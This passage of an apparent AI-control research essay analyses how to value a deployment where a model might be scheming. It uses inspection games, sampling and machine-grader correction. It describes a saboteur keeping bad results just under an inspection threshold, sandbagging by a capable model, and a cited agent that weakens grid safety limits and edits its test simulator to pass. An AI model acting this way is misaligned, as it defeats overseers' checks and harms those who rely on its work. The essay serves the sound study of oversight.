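A model that prepares a company's accounts might also leak the payroll file. The leak doesn't make the accounts worse, but an honest model would not have caused it, so it is a cost of sabotage. Whether it should enter V depends on how bad it could be. If the leak would do at most 40 units of damage and has a 1% chance of happening, it lowers the expected value by at most 0.4 units, which the evaluator can subtract.

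If the same access could expose trade secrets worth a million units, a 0.1% chance of losing them would subtract 1,000 units from V. The score would then depend more on a guess about that probability than on the quality of the accounts. A harm like this needs a separate limit. V should include only harms for which someone can give a maximum that is small compared with the value of the work.

The maximum has to cover the whole harm, including parts that are hard to measure. A US government commission had measured the cost of murder by the victims' lost earnings. In *Crime and Punishment*, an economic analysis of law enforcement, Becker (1974) pointed out that this left out the value society places on life itself. An evaluator who measured a payroll leak by the hours engineers spent closing it would similarly leave out the harm to the employees whose salaries became public.

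### Honest and deliberate errors

Suppose two models each convert a price from dollars to euros wrongly, one by accident and the other on purpose, and each error leads a shop to sign a bad contract that costs it 4 units. Both errors lower V by the same amount because the formula for V has no term for motive. A penalty for malice would make V lower than the value the shop actually received. Knowing which error was deliberate would help the shop predict what each model will do next, but it doesn't change what the contracts cost.

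Deliberate errors can do more harm on average than honest ones, because a saboteur can choose where to make them. Suppose an error would do 2 units of damage in each of 900 tasks and 22 units in each of another 100. The average is 4, so 50 errors made at random would do about 200 units of damage. If a saboteur makes all 50 in the most sensitive tasks, they do 1,100. An evaluator can account for this without considering intent by counting the damage each error actually does. Applying the average from honest mistakes would badly understate the damage from sabotage.

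### How much sabotage is worth tolerating

Since checking costs money, the plan with the highest V will usually let some bad work through. Suppose a check costs 0.3 units per result and always finds a bad one, which turns a loss of 4 units into a loss of 0.2. If a share r of the results is bad, leaving them unchecked costs 4r per result and checking costs 0.3 + 0.2r. Checking pays when

4r > 0.3 + 0.2r

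or when r is greater than 0.3/3.8, about 7.9%. The costs for 1,000 results are:

| Share of bad results | Cost with no checks | Cost of checking everything |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | 304 |
| 5% | 200 | 310 |
| 7.9% | 316 | 316 |
| 15% | 600 | 330 |

At a rate of 5%, the company does better to accept 50 bad results than to pay to find them. This holds even if all 50 are deliberate, provided they do no more damage than honest errors. Checking half of the results would cost 255 units, halfway between the two figures for that row. Because the cost changes linearly with the share of results checked, checking everything or nothing is always cheapest, except at a rate of exactly 7.9%, where every policy costs the same.

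The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a similar rule for factories in *Out of the Crisis*. As SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains, a manufacturer should divide the cost of inspecting a part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. The manufacturer should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is higher than this ratio, and no parts if it is lower.

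In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit, and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30. Testing would have saved money only if more than 1% of the circuits were defective. Only 0.015% were, but the company tested all 60 circuits in each television, wasting almost $18 per set. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. Checking would save money if more than 0.05% of transactions contained mistakes, and 0.1% did, so the store should have checked every one.

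Deming's rule assumes that a bad part always makes the finished product fail a final test, so the manufacturer finds every defect before the product ships and pays only for the repair. Many AI deployments have no such test, and an error that someone believes may do harm for years. The comparison then has to use the whole damage, h, instead of the cost of a repair.

The threshold changes considerably with the assumptions. If believing an error costs 10 units instead of 4, checking is worthwhile above 3.1%, so the company should no longer ignore a 5% rate. If the check finds only half of the bad results, the threshold at h = 4 doubles to 15.8%. If it finds them all but also leads reviewers to discard a tenth of the good results, at a cost of 1.2 units each, the threshold is about 10.7%.

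### Becker's optimal amount of crime

Becker's 1968 essay reaches a similar conclusion about law enforcement. He asks "how many offenses should be permitted", which he admits is a strange way to put the problem. His answer, as Fleury (2019) summarises it in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, is that crime and fighting it are both costly, so there is an optimal amount of crime, at which society's total loss is lowest.

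Write n for the number of offences, q for the probability that an offence leads to conviction, and f for the cost of the punishment to the offender. Becker's total loss is

L = D(n) + C(q, n) + sqfn

D is the net damage from the offences, C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the last term is the cost of punishment to society. The multiplier s is about zero for a fine, because someone else receives the money the offender pays. It is greater than 1 for imprisonment, because society also pays for guards and buildings.

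The three terms in Becker's formula resemble the damage from believed errors, the cost of oversight and the cost of responding to a caught model. That response is more like imprisonment than a fine, because a company that withdraws and retrains its model pays for the retraining and loses the model's work, and nobody receives a payment in return. Becker calculates net damage by subtracting offenders' gains from the harm to victims, whereas V measures what the deployment is worth to the developer and doesn't count whatever a schemer gains by sabotage.

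In Becker's analysis, the best level of enforcement is usually moderate rather than all or nothing, because he assumes that people commit fewer offences when conviction becomes more likely or punishment more severe. Society should increase enforcement until the last increase costs as much as it saves. Deming could treat the defect rate as fixed, because integrated circuits don't become more reliable when a factory plans to test them.

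### When the saboteur responds to the rule

A scheming model might respond to enforcement as Becker's offenders do. If it knew that the company started checking only above 7.9%, it could keep the share of bad results at 7.8% indefinitely. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis 1989) calls the mistake of ignoring such responses the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. It contrasts deciding whether to carry an umbrella when it may rain with deciding whether to speed when the police may be patrolling. Rain doesn't depend on anyone's plans, but police and drivers respond to each other.

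Avenhaus analyses such a contest between ticket inspectors and passengers. Checking everyone would waste money because everyone would buy a ticket, but if inspectors checked nobody, nobody would pay. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the share of passengers without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, and the share checked equals the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and checks that cost €1.50 each, 2.5% of passengers travel without a ticket and inspectors check 5%.

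The same reasoning applies to the deployment if a schemer gains from unnoticed sabotage and loses when it is caught. The company will check only some of the results if checking and not checking cost it the same, which happens when 7.9% of the results are bad. This is the rate at which checking random defects becomes worthwhile, but with a strategic saboteur it is also the share of bad results the company should expect, at a total cost of 316 units per 1,000 results. This share includes honest errors, so if 2% of the results are wrong by accident, the schemer spoils another 5.9%. Avenhaus likewise found that unintentional violations, such as leaving a season ticket at home, make little difference to his results.

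Tsebelis points out that in contests of this kind, a change in one side's payoffs changes the other side's behaviour. If the cost of a check fell from 0.3 to 0.15 units, the company would check the same share of results as before, but the schemer would have to reduce the share of bad results to about 3.9%. How often the company checks depends on what the schemer stands to gain and lose.

The company can do much better by committing in advance to a rate of checking. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes an inspector who becomes the leader in the game by announcing a strategy and sticking to it. Suppose a schemer values one unnoticed act of sabotage at 1 and being caught at −9. Sabotage then has a negative expected value if the company checks more than 10% of the results. By checking just over 10%, the company loses about 30 units per 1,000 results, less than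 a tenth of the 316 it loses without a commitment.

It is hard to commit to the checks because they will seem pointless if they work. Once the schemer stops, the share of bad results falls below 7.9%, and under Deming's rule the checks should end. SPC for Excel warns that even with "no inspection" of ordinary parts, the manufacturer must still inspect sometimes to confirm that the supplier's process is stable. A company that may have a schemer has a further reason to continue, because the checks may be keeping the share of bad results low.

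These results depend on a simple contest that may not describe a real deployment well. In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), William Bianco argued that Tsebelis should have modelled a repeated game, and Peter Ordeshook argued that two players were not enough. Both objections apply to AI deployments, where a model makes thousands of decisions and developers, customers and auditors can all respond. A company also can't calculate the right rate of checking, as a transport authority can from its fares and fines, because nobody knows what a scheming model would gain from sabotage or lose by being caught.

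A company can at least set its threshold by the damage each task allows instead of the average damage. In the example with 100 sensitive tasks, where a wrong result does 22 units of damage, checking is worthwhile if more than 1.4% of the results are bad. For the other 900 tasks, the threshold is 16.7%. Checking only the sensitive tasks costs 30 units and prevents the losses that a saboteur would find most attractive.

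## Estimating the score from a sample of the work

A company's own records overstate V because they count each believed error as a success. To find out what the work was worth, an evaluator has to recheck finished tasks more carefully than the first reviewers did. Rechecking every task might cost more than the work itself, so the evaluator grades a random sample and estimates the total from it.

The graders need to be more careful than the original reviewers. Otherwise, they would pass the same 50 believed errors in the ledger of 1,000 tasks, count 850 correct results instead of 800, and estimate V at 760 instead of 510.

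### The sample mean and its error

In the ledger, a correct result is worth 1, a discarded one −0.2 and a believed error −4. The average value per task is

0.8 × 1 − 0.15 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.57

This makes 570 units per 1,000 tasks, or 510 after the 60 for oversight. The mean of a random sample is an unbiased estimate of this average, meaning that over many repeated samples it would be right on average. The standard deviation of the individual values is

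√(0.8 × 1² + 0.15 × 0.2² + 0.05 × 4² − 0.57²) ≈ 1.13

The standard error measures how far a sample mean typically differs from the true average. It equals the standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of graded tasks. For 400 tasks it is 1.13/20, or about 0.057. About 95% of samples give a mean within 1.96 standard errors of the true average, so the margin of error is ±0.11.

Suppose a deployment has 100,000 tasks in the same proportions as the ledger. A typical sample of 400 would put V at 510 units per 1,000 tasks, plus or minus 111. The trusted model's 450 is well inside that range, so we can't conclude from the sample that the stronger model is worth using. An estimate from 400 graded tasks would be about as precise for a deployment of ten million tasks.

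Small changes take many more grades to detect. An evaluator usually wants at least 80% power, which means finding a real change four times out of five, with a false alarm only one time in twenty when nothing has changed. This requires

n ≈ (2.8 × standard deviation / size of the change)²

For a change of 0.05 per task, n is about 4,000 if the evaluator already knows the value to compare with. To compare two plans from separate samples, the evaluator needs about 8,000 grades for each. Running both plans on the same tasks can make the required sample much smaller, because a hard task tends to lower both results. If the two results have a correlation of 0.75, about 2,000 tasks are enough, each graded once under each plan.

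An evaluator can estimate the score of a finished deployment by grading tasks picked at random from the whole of it. This works just as well if copies of the model all fail together, though that possibility makes the outcome harder to predict in advance. Grading 400 tasks from a single week is much riskier, since that week may have been unusually good or bad.

### Grading some tasks more often

An evaluator can get a better estimate from the same number of grades by grading a larger share of the tasks where errors do the most damage. In the earlier example, a believed error does 22 units of damage in the one task out of ten that is sensitive and 2 units in the rest. The evaluator might grade 200 of the 10,000 sensitive tasks and 200 of the 90,000 others. If 5% of results in each group are believed errors and the other proportions match the ledger, the sensitive tasks score −0.33 on average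 and the others 0.67. The plain average of all 400 grades is 0.17, far below the true 0.57, because sensitive tasks make up half of the sample but only a tenth of all tasks.

The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a general correction in 1952. It divides each graded value v[i] by π[i], the probability that task i would enter the sample:

Estimated total = sum of v[i] / π[i]

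Each sensitive task had a 2% chance of selection, so each graded one represents 50 tasks. Each graded task from the rest represents 450. The 200 graded sensitive tasks averaged −0.33 and the 200 others averaged 0.67, so the estimated total is 200 × 50 × (−0.33) + 200 × 450 × 0.67 = 57,000, or 0.57 per task. The margin of error is ±0.12 per task, compared with ±0.17 for a simple random sample of 400. A simple random sample would need nearly 900 graded tasks to reach ±0.12.

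The correction works only if every task has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If the evaluator grades only the tasks that customers complained about, errors that nobody noticed can't enter the sample, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

### A rare loss that the sample misses

Suppose one task in 10,000 also causes a loss of 5,000 units. This lowers the average value per task by 0.5, from 0.57 to 0.07, so the deployment is barely worth running before oversight. But a random sample of 400 tasks has a 96% chance (0.9999^400) of containing no such task. The evaluator then reports about 0.57 ± 0.11 and can't tell from the sample that the margin is far too small.

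In most of the remaining cases, the sample contains one of these tasks, and its mean falls by 5,000/400, or 12.5, to about −12. The estimate is still unbiased because a few very large underestimates balance many overestimates, but that is little help to a company that takes only one sample.

The same average loss is much easier to find if it comes in smaller pieces:

| Loss per bad task | How common | Chance that 400 grades miss them all | Grades needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
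|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 20 | About one in a billion | 60 |
| 100 | 1 in 200 | 13% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 82% | 6,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 30,000 |

Seeing one bad task is also much easier than measuring the average. If one task in 10,000 has a loss of 5,000, the standard deviation rises to about 50, and estimating the average to within ±0.11 would take about 780,000 grades.

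Low stakes avoid this problem by limiting the loss from any single decision. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano says that small payoffs per action let developers focus on average performance with a reasonable number of samples. A sample of 400 tasks would probably contain no disaster whether or not the limit holds, so the evaluator needs some other reason to believe in it, such as restrictions on what the model can access.

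### Errors that more grading doesn't remove

Sampling error shrinks as the evaluator grades more tasks, but grader error does not. Suppose a machine grader marks one in five believed errors as correct results. This affects only 1% of tasks, but the grader scores each of them 1 instead of −4, so the measured average is 0.62 instead of 0.57. A million machine grades would give 0.62 ± 0.002, which is still 0.05 too high. That bias is as large as the change that took 4,000 accurate grades to detect.

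AI graders are much cheaper than people, but how well they agree with people varies widely. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents respond to security breaches, had three AI models and a human expert mark the same work against a list of criteria. Their scores had a correlation of 0.96 and differed by more than one point on only 2% of the items. The AI graders were slightly stricter than the expert. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged which of two chatbots had given the better answer, and it agreed with the human verdict in only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. Some of that disagreement is probably because human preferences are noisy, but clear marking criteria seem to make grading easier for an AI.

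A grader's bias in favour of certain models is more harmful than random mistakes. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research showing that AI graders recognise and favour their own writing, and later work linking this to how familiar they find the text. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) gives a similar warning about code. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) points out that such a bias can distort a comparison between models even when overall agreement with people looks high. A grader from the same family as the deployed model may therefore exaggerate that model's advantage over the trusted model, although *SecRespond* found little sign of this bias.

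A grader's consistency is not good evidence of its accuracy. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes two small graders whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel. Using several graders helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models which found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. It also cites work showing that panels of smaller models from different companies can reduce bias, so the choice of graders may matter more than their number.

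### Correcting machine grades with expert ones

An evaluator can correct a machine grader by having experts grade some of the same tasks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction from 1978 for imperfect screening tests. Let θ be the true share of correct results, q₁ the chance that the grader accepts a correct result, and q₀ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The share it accepts is then

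a = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (a + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a model that is right half the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, so a real difference of 40 points appears as 24 in the raw scores. The formula recovers the true figures, but experts have to estimate q₁ and q₀ first. Lee and colleagues show that with unlimited machine grades, the remaining uncertainty depends only on the number of expert grades.

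*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that estimating the grader's error rates on one model and reusing them for another can reverse a comparison between models. In a test on biology questions, this produced a confident estimate that the more accurate of two models was the less accurate one.

Correcting one model's score with the grader's error rates on another model is a serious risk when comparing a strong model with a trusted model whose mistakes are easier to spot. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of correct results from either model, but rejects 90% of the trusted model's wrong results and only 60% of the strong model's. If the trusted model is right 65% of the time and the strong model 60%, the grader accepts 62% of the trusted model's results and 70% of the strong model's. Correcting both figures with the error rates for the trusted model gives 65%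 and 75%. The strong model then appears 10 points better, when it is actually 5 points worse.

The values in V are not just right or wrong, so a method that works for any numerical grade is more convenient. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average machine grade on all the work. They then subtract the average gap between machine and expert grades on a smaller random sample:

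Estimate = average machine grade − average of (machine grade − expert grade)

The biased grader above gives an average of 0.62 over 100,000 tasks. If experts grade 400 of these and find that the machine is too generous by 0.05 on average, the estimate is 0.57. Its margin of error is

±1.96 × √(variance of the gap / 400 + variance of the machine grades / 100,000)

which comes to about ±0.05, less than half the ±0.11 from 400 expert grades alone. Experts working without the machine would have to grade about 2,000 tasks to do as well. The method is closely related to older techniques for surveys, in which statisticians combine a small sample with cheaper information about the whole population.

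This calculation also depends on low stakes. The machine and the experts disagree on only 1% of tasks, so a sample of 400 contains about four disagreements. About 2% of such samples contain none, and the evaluator then reports 0.62 ± 0.006. If the rare disagreements involved much larger losses, missing them would be a far more serious error.

A poor machine grader can also make the estimate less precise. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the machine's contribution by an adjustable weight, which falls to zero if the machine's grades are useless. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the grader is biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains. The claim in *PPI++* that the result is never worse than using expert grades alone is true only for large samples, because the evaluator has to estimate the best weight from the same few expert grades.

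*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed grades, the method helps only if the correlation between machine and expert grades is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of expert grades. The threshold is 0.2 for 27 expert grades and 0.05 for 400, so a weak machine grader is more likely to be useful when experts have graded a lot.

The choice of method can matter more than whether machine grades are used. With 200 expert grades of a model that is right half the time, the expert grades alone give a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points. Adding unlimited machine grades from the grader with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 widens the margin to about ±9 under the correction for screening tests, but narrows it to about ±5.5 under the weighted method.

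Lee and colleagues' correction is less precise, but it still holds if the share of correct results changes after the experts have finished grading, provided that the grader's error rates stay the same. Methods like *PPI++* can become biased when that share changes, so the company would need new expert grades whenever the work changed. Evaluators also have to be careful about choosing tasks based on earlier grades. Most applications of these methods to AI evaluation assume that tasks aren't chosen this way, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although some newer versions allow it.

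### When the work is open-ended research

All these corrections assume the experts are right, which is a stronger assumption for research than for spreadsheets. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for the best-qualified graders they could find, and chose researchers to grade AI work on questions from their own papers. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

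The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves, but they dropped promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal could exist.

AI reviewers were milder than the experts. The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds but usually gave only a "weak reject". One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave this too much weight. The AI reviews identified many of the same faults as the experts, but listed the most damaging ones alongside minor complaints. A grader can therefore notice an error and still misjudge how much it lowers the value of the work.

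Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or would reject almost anything. Their study provides some evidence about q₀, but not about q₁.

The experts' grades may also be biased, because the experts knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also far too few to estimate a success rate. Agents that produced acceptable papers half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. But grading more papers would be slow, because each review took days of an expert's time. At two days each, 400 papers would take 800 working days.

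Ordinary peer review is easier to obtain but noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments from 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Independent disagreements like these average out over a large sample. But adding reviewers from the same field won't correct a bias the whole field shares, such as overrating a certain kind of result.

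Grader error can also grow when a model revises its work to get a higher score from the grader. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained models to score well with one automatic grader and checked the results with a larger one that stood in for human judgement. As training went on, the score from the first grader kept rising, while the score from the larger one rose and then fell.

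Kirgis and colleagues saw little of this in 2026. Many rounds of revision did not persuade the agents' AI reviewer, but the logs contained no significant attempts to misrepresent results. The agents responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and one expert found the finished paper so heavily hedged that it obscured what the agent had done.

### Guessing what an honest model would have done

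The logs suggest that the papers were poor because the agents' ability was limited. A capable model holding back could have produced the same papers and received the same grades. A graded sample from a real deployment therefore estimates either S or U, but the grades don't show which.

In an experiment, researchers can measure the aligned counterpart's value by grading the ordinary model they made the saboteur from. A company deploying a model can't do this, because it has no version that it knows is honest.

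The company can at least put limits on the missing figure. In the ledger, the counterpart must be worth at least the 510 units that the model delivered, since it has the same abilities and does its best. It can't be worth more than 940, the value of 1,000 perfect results minus oversight. The recovery share could be almost anything within those limits:

| Assumed value of the counterpart | Recovery share |
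|---|---|
| 510 | 100% |
| 600 | 40% |
| 700 | 24% |
| 861 | 15% |
| 940 | 12% |

Other evidence can narrow the range only slightly. The original NeurIPS papers show that people could make progress on the questions, but they don't show that Opus 4.8 could have. What a model can do also depends on its setup. Trial runs without step-by-step reasoning produced worse papers, and two-thirds of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed thought that a failure might be due to the software the agent worked through. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways, which makes that explanation less likely.

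Even if the company knew that the counterpart was worth exactly 861 and the trusted model exactly 450, sampling error in V would leave the recovery share uncertain. An estimate of 510 ± 111 for V, from a sample of 400 tasks, would be consistent with any recovery share from −12% to 42%.

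## What the single number hides

Deployments that went very differently can have the same total value.

### Three ways to score 510

The table shows three deployments of 1,000 tasks, with the usual costs of 0.2 units for a discarded result and 4 for a believed error:

| | Scheming model | Weak but honest model | Capable honest model, checked too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tasks | 800 | 705 | 950 |
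| Wrong and discarded | 150 | 275 | 50 |
| Wrong and believed | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Oversight | 60 | 60 | 430 |
| **V** | **510** | **510** | **510** |

The company should retrain or replace the scheming model and give the weak model easier tasks. The only change the capable model needs is fewer checks, and with 60 units of oversight it would score 861. Choosing the wrong remedy can greatly reduce V. If the company mistook the scheming model for an honest one and stopped checking it, people would believe all 200 wrong results, and V would fall to 800 − 4 × 200 = 0.

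An evaluator has to fill in the whole ledger to calculate V, and can look there for what produced the score. Excessive checking is easy to spot because the ledger shows 430 units of oversight. The ledger is less useful for detecting scheming, because an honest model could also get 800 tasks right and have 50 believed errors. To tell a scheming model from an honest one, the company needs other evidence, such as whether the errors fall mostly where they do the most damage.

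V has no term for the model's motives. That is correct for valuing finished work, but the company probably uses the same model elsewhere. Suppose it has 20 other deployments, each with a choice between the earlier plans A (U = 100, S = 40) and B (U = 90, S = 70). If the probability of scheming is 10%, plan A is better, at 94 units against 88. If evidence from the first deployment raises the probability to 60%, plan A is worth 64 units and plan B 78, so switching all 20 deployments to plan B gains 280 units. If the model also has a job where a schemer would have a 1% chance of causing a million-unit loss, the expected loss there rises from 1,000 units to 6,000. The 510 includes none of the value of this evidence, which may be far greater than the value of the deployment it came from.

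In an example from Redwood Research, a developer that learns scheming is likely can accept more "inaction risk", the danger that somebody else causes a catastrophe while the developer holds back. A defender of the single number can fairly say that evidence about scheming belongs in the estimate of p, but then the company has to report it separately from V.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an AI system with a single objective can explain a bad decision only by describing the situation it perceived and saying that its action maximised its reward. A system with separate objectives can also show which tradeoff it made and what would have happened under a different one.

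### Losses concentrated in one kind of work

Suppose a model does 10,000 tasks of equal value, of which 500 are safety research. It spoils half of the safety research and does everything else well. It has spoiled 250 tasks, so its average score is 97.5%. A model that made mistakes at random in 2.5% of its tasks would have the same score but would spoil only 12 or 13 of the safety tasks on average.

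The obvious reply is that the tasks should not have had equal value if the company cares more about safety research. Giving the safety tasks more weight does lower the score:

| Value of each safety task | Share of total value delivered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 89.6% |
| 20 | 74.4% |
| 100 | 58.0% |

A reader who sees only 74.4% can't tell whether the model spoiled half of the safety research or about a quarter of everything. The weights help only if the company guessed in advance which work a schemer would spoil. If the model spoiled one customer's work instead, the extra weight on safety research would make the score look better.

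A breakdown by type of task is more informative, and the evaluator can often get one from the sample already graded. A random sample of 400 tasks would contain about 20 safety research tasks. About 10 of these would be spoiled, and no tasks outside safety research would be. If errors were equally likely in every task, the chance of all ten falling in safety research would be about one in ten trillion. Weaker patterns need more caution, because an evaluator who compares dozens of groups will find some differences by luck.

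Measuring the damage takes more grading than detecting it. With only 20 safety tasks, the estimate of the spoiled share could be off by more than 20 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would require grading about 220 of the 500.

### More correct work and more errors

A total also allows gains in one place to make up for losses in another. Suppose the company in the ledger doubles the model's work to 2,000 tasks without spending more on oversight. The model gets 1,600 right, reviewers discard 200 wrong results, and people believe another 200. The total value is

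V = 1,600 − (0.2 × 200) − (4 × 200) − 60 = 700

V has risen from 510 to 700, even though believed errors have quadrupled from 50 to 200 and the value per task has fallen from 0.51 to 0.35.

A defender would say that the score is doing its job. If a believed error really costs 4 units, the additional correct results are worth more than the additional errors, and a company that refused them would lose 190 units. This is right as far as it goes, but the larger deployment depends much more heavily on the estimate of h, the damage per believed error:

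| Damage per believed error (h) | V with 1,000 tasks | V with 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 560 | 900 |
| 4 | 510 | 700 |
| 6 | 410 | 300 |
| 8 | 310 | −100 |

The two deployments have the same V when h is about 5.3. If the evaluator underestimates h by one unit, V is too high by 50 in the smaller deployment and by 200 in the larger one. A report that gave only the V scores, 510 and 700, would leave out this difference in risk.

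The customers who act on the errors may also be different people from those who benefit from the extra work. Vamplew and colleagues argue that any decision affecting several groups has to consider several objectives. A company can still add up the gains and losses, but it has to decide how much each group's losses count.

### When the developer and the safety advocate disagree

A single number can serve both Shlegeris's "rushed reasonable developer" and the person pushing for safety, because they want the same things. Under what he calls "limited political will", the developer and that person value outcomes differently, so no one number suits both.

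Suppose the developer puts the damage from a believed error at 4 units, and the advocate puts it at 10 because of harm to people outside the company. For the developer, doubling the work raises V from 510 to 700. For the advocate, it lowers V from 210 to −500. An evaluator could average their figures, but the result would depend on the weights. The larger deployment scores higher only if the developer's figures get more than about 79% of the weight.

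Evidence can settle some of these disagreements. Redwood Research points out that a developer may share the advocate's values and differ only about how likely the risks are. While they still disagree, an evaluator can publish U and S and let each side use its own probability of scheming. If they disagree about values, evidence about scheming won't help much, but the evaluator can publish the number of believed errors and let each side decide how bad an error is.

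Bargaining also requires two numbers. In the simplest case in the Redwood Research post, the developer agrees to changes up to a fixed total cost, and the advocate chooses them. Suppose the developer will give up 100 units, and there are three possible measures:

| Measure | Cost to the developer | Value to the advocate | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 300 | 240 |
| Y | 40 | 120 | 80 |
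| Z | 90 | 330 | 240 |

The advocate should choose X and Y, which together cost exactly 100 and are worth 420. The last column alone makes Y look like the worst choice and doesn't show which measures the developer could afford.

Even separate scores for safety and usefulness may not predict what the developer does. Shlegeris warns that a developer under pressure from regulators, staff or the public will try to satisfy those groups, who may not know which measures work best. The developer might then adopt a measure because it is easy to explain or verify.

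The disagreement should usually be milder when stakes are low, because spoiled product code costs the developer money too. The disagreement is likely to be worse for safety research, since a developer who doubts the risks will see little loss if that research is spoiled.

### What happens when the score becomes a target

People can also start to pursue a score for its own sake. *The Changing North Star of AI Control*, a 2026 essay, argues that this may be happening with the safety-usefulness frontier. After spending three months combining safety measures to improve the tradeoff, its author came to worry that frontiers were easy to optimise and publish but only loosely related to how fast a company could catch a scheming model in real use.

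The essay compares this with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Researchers in that field had spent a lot of time on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler parts, and on reducing the autoencoders' error in reproducing that activity. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a more pragmatic approach because it had concluded that improving such numbers had not brought it much closer to its real aims.

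The essay favors reducing the time a bad model has to act. After a model is flagged, a company may take weeks to investigate, escalate and get legal advice, and the model may keep working throughout. V can include this delay if the evaluator scores the whole period. In the ledger, a scheming model that handles 1,000 tasks a month is worth 351 units a month less than an aligned one, so a six-week delay loses roughly 500 units. In this respect V is better than a frontier measured in a short experiment. But a deployment score leaves out whatever happens before deployment. The essay's main example is an incident that Alibaba reported, in which models diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency during training.

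V also creates a bad incentive. Catching a believed error raises V by 3.8 units, but if a grader overlooks the error and records it as correct work, the reported V rises by 5. So a team that wants a higher score gains more from a careless grader than from a careful reviewer. The company can reduce this problem by having people outside the team choose the sample, grade it and estimate h.

Researchers have had a similar argument about auditing models for hidden flaws. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposed developing a measure of progress for the field. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that "numbers-go-up science" was an oxymoron, because great science comes from new ways of seeing a problem, which can't be compared numerically with the old ones. Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but said he was defending a specific metric that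 could be good if researchers developed it properly.

A control researcher distinguished between a metric that guides research today and one that will be useful once models pose a real risk, and thought control's main advantage was in the second. V also seems better suited to use once models pose a real risk. A company can use V to compare plans for work it needs done, but a researcher who raises V on artificial tasks may only have learned how to do well on those tasks.

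### Does a theorem rule out a single objective?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a result that seems to raise a much stronger objection. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brought them about, as V does. In one of their examples, a highly capable coding agent manages an energy grid, and its objective rewards it for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

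The theorem gives a minimum for how much information the objective must contain about the designer's real preferences if the agent is to avoid catastrophe:

I ≥ D / a

Here I is that information, and D grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome. The denominator, a, is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If a is small, the objective has to cover many alternatives, because most safe outcomes will be unattainable. For example, if it takes 1,000 bits to identify a safe outcome, a is one in a million, and the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale that goes up to 1, the minimum for I is about 500 million bits. Marklund and colleagues think that for a real coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

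The result assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for a fixed objective. It also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. A second theorem relaxes the independence assumption by letting outcomes within a group share a value, but the groups must still be independent.

The theorem is less relevant when an evaluator uses V to compare a few plans, because no powerful agent is maximising V. It would be more relevant if a company trained a highly capable model to maximise V. Even then, in a low-stakes setting, each decision has a limited effect and developers have time to correct the objective. Marklund and colleagues expect such corrections to help, but they don't say when they would be enough.

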